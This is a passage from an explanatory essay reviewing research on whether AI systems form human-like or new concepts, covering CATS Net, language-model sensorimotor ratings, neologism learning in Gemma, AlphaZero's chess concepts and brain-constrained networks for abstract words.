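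These results are hard to compare with CATS Net's, because Chen and colleagues compared vectors inside the network and Du and colleagues compared choices. The method can matter a lot, as Du and colleagues found when they tried both on Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures. A similarity matrix based on its choices correlated at 0.70 with the human one, but a matrix based on distances between its internal vectors correlated at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The average of 30 CATS Nets correlated at 0.29 with SPOSE49, on more objects and with a different kind of correlation. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that CATS Net's concepts are more human-like than the other models'.

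Chen and colleagues could accept all this, because their objection is to where the concepts come from. ChatGPT's training text was full of what people say about food, tools and animals, so "spontaneously" in the 2025 report can only mean that nobody trained the models on the odd-one-out task. Text does leave out part of human concepts, however. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived concepts from text models and used them to predict the human choices. Accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling of about 68 per cent, and the concepts diverged from human judgments on visual dimensions.

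### What text leaves out

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that psychologists have also used with thousands of people. Six scales covered senses (for example, how much one experiences a flower through smell), and five covered parts of the body (how much one experiences it by moving the torso). The other seven, such as pleasantness and how easily one can imagine the thing, were not about a particular sense or movement.

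For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's ratings less closely than another person's ratings did. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were a worse match.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

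GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Of the other three models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while Google's Gemini, like GPT-4, was also trained on pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

To see what pictures added, the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. If pictures helped, the gains should be largest on the scales that correlate most strongly with vision in people's ratings. The strength of that correlation explained 70 per cent of the variation in the gains for the OpenAI pair and 26 per cent for the Google pair.

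Pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways. In the human ratings, taste is almost unrelated to vision (0.01), so pictures probably don't explain why GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement on taste and GPT-4 only 0.05. Gemini had pictures too, and still fell 5.03 short.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The models had to rate how people experience each word, so a model could answer well from knowledge about people, without any experience of its own. Xu and colleagues point out that people born blind have colour concepts much like those of sighted people, and must have learned them largely from language. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's answers. Perhaps the model had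 already learned much of the information from text, and the extra training taught it to use that information.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that people acquire concepts both through the senses and movement and from language alone. CATS Net has only a small part of the first route. It learned from still photographs, so it has less information about taste, smell and all five scales of movement than GPT-3.5, which learned from descriptions of them. Multimodal language models also learn from pictures, but they learn most of what they know from words, while CATS Net needs words only to sort its training pictures.

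### Teaching a model a new word

Xinhua's claim about new concepts is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers have added concepts to trained language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed *neologism learning*, in which the researcher adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary, puts it into ordinary requests, and uses gradient descent to adjust only that word's vector. The model's output is therefore unchanged whenever the word is absent. Chen and colleagues add a concept to a trained CATS Net in nearly the same way.

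Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried it at Google DeepMind on Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. For each concept, such as answering in a single sentence, they took 700 questions and had a stronger model write three answers to each that showed the concept. They asked Gemma the same questions followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Training favoured the stronger model's answers over Gemma's usual ones.

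They scored each word on 100 new questions by the share of the gap it closed,

(x − b) / (t − b),

where b is Gemma's usual behaviour, t the behaviour in the training answers and x the behaviour with the new word. Gemma's answers usually ran to 42.9 sentences, and the training answers to 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98 per cent of the gap, which means answers of about two sentences. Over seven concepts the average was 92 per cent. The failure was the word for long answers, at 36 per cent.

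Gemma could also describe its new words, although it had never trained on descriptions of them. It described the word for wrong answers with the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared such an answer to a digital shrug. A model can make up a plausible description, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced each new word with its description and measured the behaviour again. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. For the word that made Gemma overuse "like", the description closed only 32 per cent, compared with 103 per cent for the word itself.

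When asked for synonyms of an early version of the single-sentence word, Gemma offered "lack". English speakers wouldn't take "a lack answer" to mean a short one, but asking for one cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes such synonyms as consistent for the model while making little sense to people. "Lack" is a small-scale example of two models sharing a meaning that is unfamiliar to their users.

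Most of the seven concepts were hardly new, since English can already express "short" and "flattering". In a later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a new concept by training one word to stand for answers that a stronger Gemini model would be more likely to produce. That property has no ordinary name and would be hard to explain to another person. The new word gave some control over it, while showing Gemma a few examples in the request generally didn't.

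A new word is a single list of numbers, learned from examples, that makes a frozen network behave differently. CATS Net's concepts work the same way, and Chen and colleagues' test of understanding requires nothing more. The examples were text, however, so the word did not form from anything like sight. Textual inversion does use images. It learns a word for a particular teapot from a handful of photographs, and people can then use that word in an ordinary sentence. In each case a person chose the concept and collected the examples, as was also true of CATS Net, so if "spontaneously" rules out language models, it rules out CATS Net as well.

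Larger models may be able to learn a new word without gradient descent. Hewitt and colleagues also tried defining each new word with ten examples in the prompt. Gemma did far worse this way than with a trained vector, but Gemini 2.5 Pro learned to use the words quite well without any change to its weights. The word's meaning lasts only as long as the examples remain in the conversation.

Models from 2026 can also find what unlabelled pictures have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each described 1,059 grids of 64 pictures. Each grid illustrated one dimension that the researchers had extracted from vision networks. All three models identified round objects in one grid, but Claude and Gemini replied that no single theme connected the pictures in another. The study found the descriptions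 informative but not good enough to replace human judgments.

CATS Net can't do this, because it has to be given a category before it can learn it. But "round" is an existing concept, so naming it shows recognition more than invention. A harder test would show the model pictures that share a feature English has no word for, then have it sort new pictures by that feature. Xinhua's claim that language models are "incapable" would need evidence of failure on a test like that, and neither the news report nor the paper provides any.

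### Chess ideas that nobody had named

AlphaZero, a system without language, is the best example of a machine forming concepts that no person chose. It learned chess by playing against itself, without copying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and count something as knowledge only if another player can learn and use it.

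AlphaZero decides on a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the network's internal activity at every step t of each, **z**ₜ⁺ for the preferred line and **z**ₜ⁻ for the other. They then searched for the vector **v** with

smallest Σ|vᵢ|, such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for all t.

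The condition says that the concept is at least as strongly present all along the better line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of **v** to zero and so keeps the concept simple. If the activity is (2, 1) on the better line and (1, 3) on the worse one, the vector (1, 0) qualifies and (0, 1) doesn't. (As printed, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference.)

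To find the candidates worth teaching, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct each remaining vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games, and dropped 27.1 per cent of those. Together, the two stages would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

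Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total of 11 extra puzzles. Any set of whole-number changes that fits those results has a standard error of at least about 0.32 across concepts. The average gain is still more than two and a half times that minimum.

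A more important limitation is that no grandmaster studied random positions as a control. The early version of AlphaZero learned less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

Unlike CATS Net, AlphaZero was not given categories and formed its own by learning to win. Its input, however, was a coded chessboard, not a picture. CATS Net's student received a concept as a vector and needed no training, whereas AlphaZero's pupils, human and machine, had to learn from examples. AlphaZero is not a language model, so it doesn't support the claim that language models form new concepts. It does show that a network can form useful concepts without words, given a goal and a way to keep score.

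### Concepts that nobody can photograph

Chen and colleagues write that CATS Net mainly handles things one can see, and that "justice" and "freedom" are harder because they have no bounded physical form and people disagree about them. In *Verbal Symbols Support Concrete but Enable Abstract Concept Formation*, Dobler, Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2024) studied why such concepts might need words. They used a *brain-constrained* network, whose layers represent areas of the human cortex and whose learning imitates that of nerve cells.

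Unlike CATS Net, this network was trained without correct answers. Connections grew stronger between units that were active together and weaker between units that were active at different times. Some layers represented seeing and moving the hands, and others represented hearing and speaking, so the researchers could present instances of a concept either alone or each with the same spoken word.

*New paper*, from Freie Universität Berlin, explains how concrete and abstract concepts differed. Every instance of a concrete concept activated an overlapping set of units because the instances share features, as poodles, huskies and chihuahuas do. Instances of an abstract concept overlapped only in part because they need not all share a feature. For example, raising a hand in a poll, voting on an issue and electing a representative are all democratic, but there need not be a feature common to all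 three.

In a toy version, a link gains 1 each time both its units are active and loses 0.5 each time only one is. If three dogs all activate units a, b and c, every link among those units reaches 3. Three democratic acts might activate a and b, then b and c, then a and c. Each pair is active together in one act, and only one of its units is active in each of the other two, so its link ends at 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If a unit for the word is also active every time, its link to each of a, b and c ends at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the acts are connected, but only through the word.

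The full network behaved similarly. Without words, concrete concepts produced strong circuits that stayed active after the input ended, which the researchers treat as a form of working memory, while abstract concepts produced weak activity that soon faded. With words, both kinds produced strong, lasting circuits. Freie Universität Berlin's *Verbal Symbols Support Concrete but Enable Abstract Concept Formation* (2024) gives "sun" and "run" as examples of concepts that can form without language, and "justice" and "democracy" as examples of those that need it.

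In *What is so difficult about abstract words, anyways?*, presented at a conference in March 2026, Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller describe a newer version that separates two parts of the failure. Without a word, the circuits for abstract concepts such as "force" and "obey" responded to the instances that had formed them, but didn't extend to the rest of the concept or stay active. With a word, they did both, but took longer to form than the circuits for concrete concepts. The researchers connect this delay with the fact that infants learn concrete words first.

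How far this applies to people depends on whether real abstract concepts have the structure that the researchers built in. They made instances of each abstract concept overlap only partly, but kept the word identical every time. Given those choices and that learning rule, it's not very surprising that the word linked the instances. Any other signal that recurred with every instance, such as a feeling of being treated unfairly, might have done the same for "justice". The network also learned each word only as a sound, whereas people hear explanations and arguments about justice, which a repeated sound can't convey.

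Still, the Berlin experiment compares learning with and without the word, which CATS Net can't do. Every picture in CATS Net comes with a label, and the label groups the pictures into a concept. If someone trained it on photographs of courtrooms, protest marches and children sharing a cake, all labelled "justice", it might find one vector that accepts them all. But that vector would only detect those kinds of scene, and would miss a fair decision made over the telephone. So CATS Net can't show that concepts form without language, although a finished vector works without any word. If Dobler and colleagues are right, removing the labels would make "justice" much harder to learn but barely affect "dog".

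Language models have the opposite problem, because they have many words for abstract things but little besides words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people listed the properties of abstract nouns and repeated them with 21 language models, including leading ones. It found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. People mention things they sense and do, other people, and feelings, and for emotions they draw especially on sensations from inside the body.

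Xu and colleagues had found no overall link between how concrete a word was and how well the models matched people, although the models may have matched people's sensory ratings better for concrete words. Their models only had to give ratings, whereas those in *The Grounding Gap* had to come up with the properties themselves. *The Grounding Gap* also reports evidence of features inside Gemma related to the senses and movement, internal states and social life, so a model may hold more of this knowledge than its list of properties for "justice" shows.
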